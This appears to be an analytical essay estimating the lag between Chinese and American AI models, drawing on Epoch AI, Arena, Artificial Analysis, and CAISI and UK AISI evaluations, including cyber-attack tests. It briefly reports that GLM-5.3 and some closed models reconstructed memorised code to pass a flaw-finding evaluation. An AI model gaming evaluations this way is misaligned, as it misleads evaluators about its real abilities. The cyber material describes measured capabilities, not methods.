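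The measured lag also depends on which date is used for each model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so Kimi K2.5 came 13 months after the announcement but nine months after the release. Epoch AI and CAISI both count from release, which is at least public. Test dates are worse because they also depend on how busy the evaluators were. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April, still had no ECI score when Epoch AI published its May comparison. None of these dates shows when a company first had the model, or whether it had a better one that it never released.

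Date matching cannot give a lag for an American model that no Chinese model has matched yet. At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, so the lag behind o3 was at least eight months and still growing. An average over matched models would have left o3 out and made China look closer than it was. Epoch AI avoids this by computing a lag for every day. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model shortens it, so a lag quoted on the day of a Chinese release is usually near its lowest. Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months would have grown to 6.4 months by mid-September if no better Chinese model had appeared.

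A model's score also depends on how much computation it may use on each question. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version that uses more computation per answer, scored three points above GPT-5.5 on the same day, a gap equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress. The ECI gives each model one score for all its reasoning settings, so GPT-5.5 has the same score with no reasoning as at its highest effort. CAISI ran its main comparison at the models' top settings and held the agent software and text allowance constant. It found that its scores on one popular programming benchmark tended to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the instructions, software and text allowance differed.

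Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In May, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, and by September it was 10.7 ahead. Rate conversion would have put the lag at 6.6 months using the first gap and 9.2 using the second. Date matching puts the lag on 28 May at a little over six months with either set of scores, because Gemini 3 Pro is the first model above Kimi K2.6 in both.

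Date matching is less sensitive to the choice of scale because it uses only the order of the models, which stays the same when the scale is stretched or squeezed. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step on such an index depends on modelling assumptions, much as the difference between IQs of 115 and 130 is not really the same as that between 85 and 100. This is a serious objection to comparing score gaps and to rate conversion, but it has much less force against date matching. Date matching still depends on the choice of tests, which can matter more than the formula. On DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks, CAISI found V4 Pro about two months behind.

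Dividing the gap by the frontier's speed gives how long ago American models were where Chinese models are now, while dividing it by China's speed gives how long China needs to reach today's American level. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months. But a Chinese developer moving at half that speed, like DeepCent in the scenario's August 2027, would need almost 14 months to gain those 8 points. During a takeoff, the first calculation would understate how long China still had to go.

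### What a month is worth

Multiplying a lag by the frontier's rate of progress converts it back into a score gap, so the gap widens if progress speeds up and the lag stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. The score gap of a Chinese company that stayed exactly six months behind throughout would therefore have nearly doubled, from about 4 points to about 7.5.

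The evidence for this speed-up is reasonable but not conclusive. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress became 1.95 times faster, slightly below the twofold threshold they had set for declaring an acceleration. On artificial data with no acceleration, their procedure wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI points to a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on a separate measure, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. But Epoch AI found no acceleration in results from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark, though it had little data from before reasoning models. The essay on the y-axis suggests that the index and the time horizon may share a measurement error.

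The gap in task length can also grow while the lag in months stays constant and the index rises at a steady rate. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months, so a follower four months behind can do tasks about half as long as the leader can. The difference is half an hour when the leader's horizon is one hour, and eight hours, or a full working day, when it is 16 hours.

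The rate may be rising again, at least at Anthropic. Globaia, summarising an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026, reports an estimate that progress there has about doubled. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. If the whole frontier went from 14 to 28 points a year, the gap would grow from 7 points to about 9 even if the lag fell from six months to four.

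DeepCent's lags in AI 2027 can be converted to points in the same way. At 14 points a year, its six-month lag in mid-2026 equals about 7 points. Its two-month lag in August 2027 equals about 12 points, because overall progress is about five times faster by then.

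## What public benchmarks and leaderboards show

Public tests are the largest body of evidence on China's lag, because anyone can look up how American and Chinese models did on the same questions. Epoch AI compared the two countries' models on its capabilities index from 2023 to December 2025. Every model at the front of the index in those years was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

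A Chinese developer took 14 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V2 did it in May 2024, scoring 125.5 points to GPT-4's 125.8, within the one-point margin that Epoch AI counts as a tie. The gap to OpenAI's newer models was smaller than a 14-month lag suggests, because OpenAI had improved little in the meantime. Its GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 scored 127.2, less than two points above DeepSeek-V2.

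At least two pairs of models in Epoch AI's data fit the four-month minimum, though Epoch AI does not name the pair behind it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-mini, and Alibaba released Qwen3-Thinking in July 2025, four months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The table extends this kind of matching to 2026. For some of the American models that led the index, it lists the first Chinese model to come within one point of it and the months between the two releases. Epoch AI's scores are from December 2025 in the first four rows, May 2026 in the next two, and September 2026 in the last.

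| American model | Released | First Chinese model within one point | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 13.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-Thinking | July 2025 | 4.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 |
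| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 |

Two rows depend on which edition of the scores is used. The December scores combine two versions of DeepSeek-V3 and would put it level with o1-mini in December 2024, before R1. The May scores separate the versions, and the original falls well short of o1-mini. The September scores move the match with o3 forward by a few weeks.

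The o1 row is relevant to AI 2027's six-month lag because the footnote behind that figure describes R1 as competitive with o1. On this index, R1 scored three points below o1, and DeepSeek matched o1 only with the updated R1 in May 2025. That is a lag of just over five months, close to the four or five months that the footnote's reasoning implies.

### Why open-weight does not mean Chinese

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months up to October 2025. For early 2026 it estimates four to six months, depending on how it counts a match. These figures don't directly measure China's lag, although nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Treating the three-month figure as China's lag would make the gap look much smaller than seven months.

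For much of the earlier period, though, the best open-weight models were not Chinese. Llama 3.1, released by the American company Meta in July 2024, scored 127.8 on the index, higher than any Chinese model released by then. The French company Mistral also had strong open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. The three-month average therefore partly measures how close Meta came to OpenAI.

Some strong Chinese models are also closed. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max but does not let people download it. In March 2026 the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. It was ten points above the highest-rated open-weight model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

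The two studies count matches by different rules, so the open-weight lag is hard to compare with the seven-month average. But the best open-weight models in early 2026 were all Chinese, so China's best model was at least as good as the best open-weight one. China's lag, measured by the same rule, was therefore no longer than the open-weight lag of four to six months.

### How a leaderboard of votes works

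When Stanford HAI reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed, it relies on Arena. A visitor to Arena types a request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. Arena then gives every model a rating, chosen so that the differences between ratings predict the votes as well as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way:

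*Share of votes for model A over model B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))*

In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. Under the rating formula, this 39-point lead means voters choose Claude about 56% of the time, excluding ties. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, which corresponds to 73% of the votes.

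Stanford HAI divides the 39-point gap by the Chinese model's rating and reports it as 2.7%. This percentage means very little, because Arena's formula uses only the differences between ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, it would predict the same votes, but the reported gap would fall to 1.6%.

The top American rating on Arena was 1,405 in February 2025, held by o1. It rose 98 points in the 13 months to March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point (2.7%) gap equals about five months of progress. This is close to Epoch AI's average lag of seven months, and the difference is smaller than the error in either estimate.

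Votes also tend to make models look more similar than they are. Many requests are easy enough that both models answer them well, so the vote is close to random. On hard requests, many visitors cannot tell which answer is right. A model that is much better at mathematics may gain only a few points on Arena, because few visitors ask for difficult mathematics and fewer can check it.

Stanford HAI's summary is also more favourable to China than its data. It describes the gap as effectively closed and says American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025. But in February 2025, when DeepSeek is supposed to have matched the top American model, R1 was five points behind o1. Thirteen months later the gap was nearly eight times as large. The annual State of AI report tracks a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will reach first place on a major leaderboard.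 By mid-2026 Chinese models were in Arena's top five, but none had taken first place and held it.

The spread among American companies is a better argument for near-parity on Arena. In March 2026 OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's, and ByteDance's was 17 points behind OpenAI's. Meta, at 1,335, was far behind all three. ByteDance, the top Chinese developer, was therefore about as close to OpenAI as OpenAI was to Anthropic, the leader. AI 2027 puts DeepCent in roughly the same position in 2026 relative to OpenBrain's American rivals.

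### The Artificial Analysis index

Of the public rankings, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows the shortest apparent time lag between Chinese models and the leading ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates the index as a weighted average of several benchmark results and chooses the weights.

scaling01 compared it with Epoch AI's index in July 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on its release. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines fitted to each country's best models differ as well. On the Artificial Analysis index they put China 2.9 months behind and have it overtake America in late 2027, while on Epoch AI's index they put China 6.1 months behind and never cross.

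scaling01 attributes much of the difference to what the tests cover. Short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out several steps with software tools, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The newsletter therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's index for general ability. That is a reasonable division, though agent tasks and programming matter most to the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario's milestones also call for long projects, and short problems say less about those.

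The ranking had changed by September. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first on 7 September, with a score of 53. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The highest-scoring Chinese open-weight model was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the electronics company Xiaomi, at 46.3. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that figure from Xiaomi's own announcement, which put GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44.

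That leaves a gap of about 12 points, or a fifth of the leader's score, on a ranking that had Kimi K3 in third place in July. Five of those points come from a single American release within three weeks. The gap on any given day depends heavily on which side released a model last.

### Leaked questions, tuning and worn-out tests

Public tests have known weaknesses, which matter most here if they favour one country. Once a test's questions are online, they can end up in the text developers use to train their next models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, is a well-documented case. Stanford HAI reports that the best models' scores on it rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI found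 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59% of the 138 problems it checked had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

Leaked benchmark questions probably make China's lag look shorter than it is. By the time a follower matches the leader's score, the questions have been public for longer and have spread further. If an American model scores 70% on fresh questions and a Chinese model scores 70% eight months later, some of the second score may come from memorized answers. The size of the effect is unknown, and it would also inflate the scores of newer American models relative to older ones.

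Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing its questions, by training it on many similar ones. There is evidence of this in both the United States and China. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to raise its Arena ranking and of possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen, and suggests that open-weight developers tune more aggressively to public tests. If so, public benchmarks would understate China's lag, since the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. scaling01 finds that the leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between August and October 2025, despite having less compute, and lists tuning to well-known tests among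 several possible reasons.

Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies have an advantage on Arena if they can test several variants privately and publish only some of them. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each measured rating has a typical error of ten points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average, which is three times the American lead in February 2025. Singh and colleagues also found that companies have unequal access to voting data, and that training on more of it improves results on tests built from Arena votes.

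Voters are also biased toward long, neatly formatted answers. Arena publishes style-adjusted ratings, which Stanford HAI uses. The adjustment accounts for length and formatting, but not for tone or for confident wrong answers. It is hard to say which country this bias favours, since any developer can train a model to write in the style voters like.

Saturation is the problem most likely to hide a real gap. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. This now happens quickly. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its designers meant to be very hard for AI. In some professional fields, such as tax and law, Stanford HAI finds as little as three points between the top 15 models. If an American developer reaches the ceiling of a test in January and a Chinese one reaches it in June, the two look equal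 from June on, even if the American developer has made large advances since January. Epoch AI's method reduces this problem, whereas a simple average of old tests would show China catching up whether or not it was.

Some tests also contain faulty questions. Stanford HAI, citing work by Truong and colleagues, reports invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% across nine common benchmarks. The rate for a whole test may be much lower than 42%, because the chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally refers to the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. Faulty questions mostly add noise and lower the highest possible score, which blurs differences between strong models from either country.

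Missing scores can instead make China's lag look longer than it is. In its December 2025 data, Epoch AI had no index score for several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-Coder-V2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1, because they had too few results. If one of them was as good as an American model that no scored Chinese model had yet matched, the measured lag is too long.

On balance, these weaknesses probably make the lag measured by public tests shorter than the real one. Leaks and saturation inherently help the follower, and evidence from private tests suggests that tuning has helped open-weight models more than closed ones. Only a very good unscored Chinese model would offset all three effects.

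### Closing, steady or widening since 2024

In May 2024, Chinese developers matched an American model 14 months after its release. By January 2025 the lag had fallen to about four months, and it has since fluctuated without a clear trend. It averages about five and a half months across the table's six matches from January 2025 onwards. The longest lags in that period were seven to eight months, for o3 and GPT-5, and Kimi K3 brought the lag back down to 4.4 months.

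The gap in points has followed a similar path. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model was about three points behind in January 2025 and about two behind in late July. The gap was nearly eight points by the end of the year and still that size in late May 2026, before Kimi K3 cut it to about five. On Arena, China was also closest in early 2025 and further behind by March 2026. The open-weight lag rose slightly, from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second covers five months, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

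The Artificial Analysis index is the main evidence that China has been closing the gap since 2025. It covers useful work, and its trend lines converged up to July 2026. But it heavily weights the kinds of tests that developers can most easily train for, and much of the gap in points reopened with the September scores. scaling01's projection that the lines will cross in late 2027 also assumes that both countries continue trends that began less than a year earlier.

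A lag that has stayed at roughly four to eight months since early 2025 fits AI 2027's early chapters reasonably well, because they put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026.

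## What evaluators find on tests developers have not seen

Held-out tests use unpublished questions, which largely removes the problem of leaked questions. The security company Irregular looked for memorised answers in GLM-5.3 by asking it to find flaws planted in open-source code. The Chinese company Z.ai launched the model in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, and cutting off internet access does not prevent it.

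The main source of held-out results for Chinese models is CAISI, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directs to evaluate them. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has published results on hacking skills.

### Two evaluations in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It covered three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months.

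In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on the 6th. The evaluation was independent of Moonshot, but all eight benchmarks were public rather than held out. K2 Thinking scored 51% and 40% on two tests of hacking skill, where GPT-5 scored 66% and 74%. It also scored below Opus 4 on both tests and on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, so on these tasks China's best model was more than five months behind. The models were much closer on knowledge and mathematics, and K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one set of competition problems.

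CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, though its own table shows larger gains than that suggests. The two models tied on one of the hacking tests, but K2 Thinking was 14 points ahead on the other and about seven points ahead on both mathematics tests.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

The eight-month figure comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI published on 1 May 2026. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks in advance, without regard to the results. They cover cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are held out. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden test cases check the new version. In ARC-AGI-2, a model has to solve abstract puzzles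 by inferring a rule from examples. CAISI used the "semi-private" set of these puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, though a few outside parties may have seen it.

The table gives the scores in percent. The last column comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which tested GLM-5.3's predecessor.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
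|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 79 | 63 | 46 | No score |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
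| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and was within five points on two more. The lag comes from the other three, ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and 33 to 39 behind GPT-5.5. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so unfamiliar questions can't fully explain the lag. Scores on these three tests are also the furthest from the maximum, while all four models score at least 90% on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests.

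V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on one software test, SWE-bench Verified, and by 34 on the other, PortBench. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 times on PortBench. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so would the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, which limit the best models' scores. CAISI's scores are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

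CAISI estimates a lag of eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. The frontier gained about 460 points on CAISI's scale between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 a month, so the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks of progress.

### The claim that the gap is widening

CAISI's text puts the American lead over Chinese models at "roughly 8 months", describes this as the usual distance, and does not claim that the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* nevertheless reported that, according to CAISI, the gap keeps widening, and contrasted this with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had held fairly steady. The Decoder took its reading from CAISI's chart, which plots each country's best models over time and fits a straight line to each country's results.

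The last point strongly affects a fitted straight line, and the last American point was unusually high. GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4 Pro and scored 1,260, while Opus 4.6, from February, scored 999. The gap between these two American models, released eleven weeks apart, is therefore more than half of the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. The Chinese line is also fitted to few models, because CAISI counts a model as frontier only if it beats every earlier one from the same country. CAISI's July report shades the range of plausible lines around each trend, but neither report tests whether the two slopes differ.

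CAISI's next estimate of the lag was shorter, at about six months. It found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. This is weak evidence that the gap was closing, because CAISI had changed the tests. The 15 benchmarks behind the July estimate leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had one of its worst results. On PortBench, the only held-out test in both reports, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the error. Together, the reports support a lag of six to eight months in the first half of 2026 but give little evidence of whether it was growing or shrinking.

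### Tests of cyber skills

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

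One of the two kinds of test UK AISI used is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, uses the same results to place V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put its lag between five and eight and a half months.

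The other kind of test is a simulated corporate network that a model has to attack in 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was longer than seven months. The headline range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

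UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

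The institutes did not estimate K3's lag in months. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score rests on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone. But CAISI's report two weeks earlier allows a minimum estimate. In that report, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Both models date from April 2026, so K3, released in mid-July, was at least three months behind on this benchmark. The comparison is slightly approximate, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier report and 24% in the later one.

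GLM-5.3 did better. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*) and found a lag of about four months, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The article also reports that Anthropic, in its own test, got working attacks from GLM-5.3 in 12% of attempts and from Mythos in 14%. If that was the April version of Mythos, this result also implies a lag of about four months. But Anthropic sells a competing product and argues that models like GLM-5.3 need stronger safeguards, so its result is best treated as support for CAISI's figure and not as a second independent estimate.

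In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI does, using a cyber-only version of Epoch AI's index. Some of the difference must come from the tests, and some may come from the starting date. CAISI made its estimate soon after the model's launch in August. If Barry counts back from a later date, his figure also includes the weeks in which no better open-weight model appeared.

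| Evaluator | Chinese model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
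| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |

The lag tends to be longer on tests that require longer attacks, and Irregular's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different set of scenarios. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model in December 2025, with GPT-5.2, so GLM-5.3 may have been as much as eight months behind.

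Japan's AI Safety Institute has also tested GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. This measures how fast Z.ai is improving, but measuring its lag also requires the dates when American models reached the same level.

Chinese models matched or beat American ones in one test on new material. The Israeli company A Security built new web applications, each with 14 planted flaws, so no model could have trained on them. It ran two Chinese models and five from Google, xAI and OpenAI in its own attack software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%. Those scores are 13 and 12 flaws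 out of 14, a difference of one flaw. A Security tested no Anthropic model, and its software may have done some of the planning that separates models on longer attacks. Still, the American models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only a few months old, and the result is hard to reconcile with a large Chinese lag in finding ordinary web flaws.

### Why a cyber lag need not hold for other skills

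UK AISI states that nobody can infer other capabilities from its cyber results, and CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 support this. The model was about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. It scored far below Opus 4.6, which was four months old, on PortBench. In mathematics, it scored about the same as the best American models.

Cyber skill also depends on decisions that have little to do with general ability. A developer can train heavily on security tasks or avoid them, and American companies restrict what their public models will do in this field. The Decoder suggests that distillation (training on another model's outputs) may help explain K3's weakness. If so, the gap could be unusually wide in the skills that American companies restrict. Progress in cyber is also uneven. UK AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps it has observed, and warns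 that its four-to-seven-month range does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

Press accounts do not always distinguish the cyber gap from the general one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, presents Epoch AI's cyber figure for GLM-5.3 as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence". The same article says that export controls and tighter protection against distillation could lengthen the general lag from 3–6 months to as much as 9. The nine-month figure is a projection, not an evaluator's measurement.

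### Long tasks and hard mathematics

METR's time horizons come from a task suite that is largely unpublished. In preliminary tests in mid-2025, METR found that DeepSeek and Qwen models could work autonomously about as well as leading American models from late 2024. In November 2025 it estimated a horizon of about 54 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, with a range of 25 to 100 minutes. That is close to its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which implies a lag of about eight months. The uncertainty in Kimi's horizon could change that lag by several months, and METR ran Kimi through an outside hosting company, which may have lowered its score.

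Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems unpublished. In early 2026, it ran several open-weight Chinese models on the first three of the test's four difficulty tiers, and their best scores were about seven months behind the frontier. However, OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to most of the unpublished problems, while Chinese developers do not. OpenAI has said that it does not train on them, but Chinese developers still have a fair reason to distrust the comparison.

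### The dispute over CAISI's method

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has used CAISI's results to promote American products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Decoder writes that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The wording of the K2 Thinking summary undersold that model's gains over V3.1, which gives some support to this suspicion.

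CAISI's numbers show less sign of bias. In September 2025 it reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It ran the Chinese models at their developers' recommended settings and first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its setup. For GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's own instructions for mathematics problems, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. UK AISI, using its own tasks, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. The two institutes cooperate, and Britain is an American ally, but their agreement is better evidence of CAISI's good faith than anything CAISI could offer itself.

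The private tests are harder to defend, because outsiders can't check whether PortBench is fair or even well made. In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description, but its July report adds only a few details. Publishing the questions would ruin the test. The evidence for the lag does not depend on PortBench alone. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an outside foundation, and by 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which anyone can run. CAISI sends its private questions outside only when it tests American models, because it runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services. Nothing suggests that either company has trained on the questions.

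Some objections concern the choice of comparison models. CAISI's table for V4 Pro leaves out GPT-5, the model on which the eight-month lag is based, so readers cannot recompute the lag from the published scores. For the cost comparison, CAISI excluded every American model that was clearly weaker on public benchmarks or clearly more expensive per word, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That rule is reasonable, but it means DeepSeek's flagship is compared with one of OpenAI's small models. The lag comes from a chart of 35 models and does not depend on which ones appear in the table.

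In its July report, CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure the most they could do. It included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. These are the right choices for measuring what each country's companies can build, but a customer comparing products would find a smaller gap in cyber skills because the public versions of the American models block some requests.

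### Held-out and public lags compared

The lags on held-out tests are close to those on broad public indexes. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus was the first Chinese model to match GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, after 7.8 months, and CAISI found that V4 Pro reached that level after eight and a half. Epoch AI's stricter estimate for open-weight models in early 2026 was six months, and CAISI estimated about six for GLM-5.2 in June. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months for open models, based on external data that covers more than cyber.

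That agreement makes sense if the broad indexes already work partly like held-out tests. Epoch AI's index includes difficult benchmarks such as FrontierMath, and its statistical method gives little weight to tests on which every strong model scores near the top. Leaks and saturation may still shorten the public lag, as suggested in the previous section, but on this evidence the effect on a broad index is a month or two at most.

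The benchmarks that developers choose themselves show a much smaller lag. DeepSeek's showed a two-month lag for V4 Pro. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than three weeks earlier. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 18 points below Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

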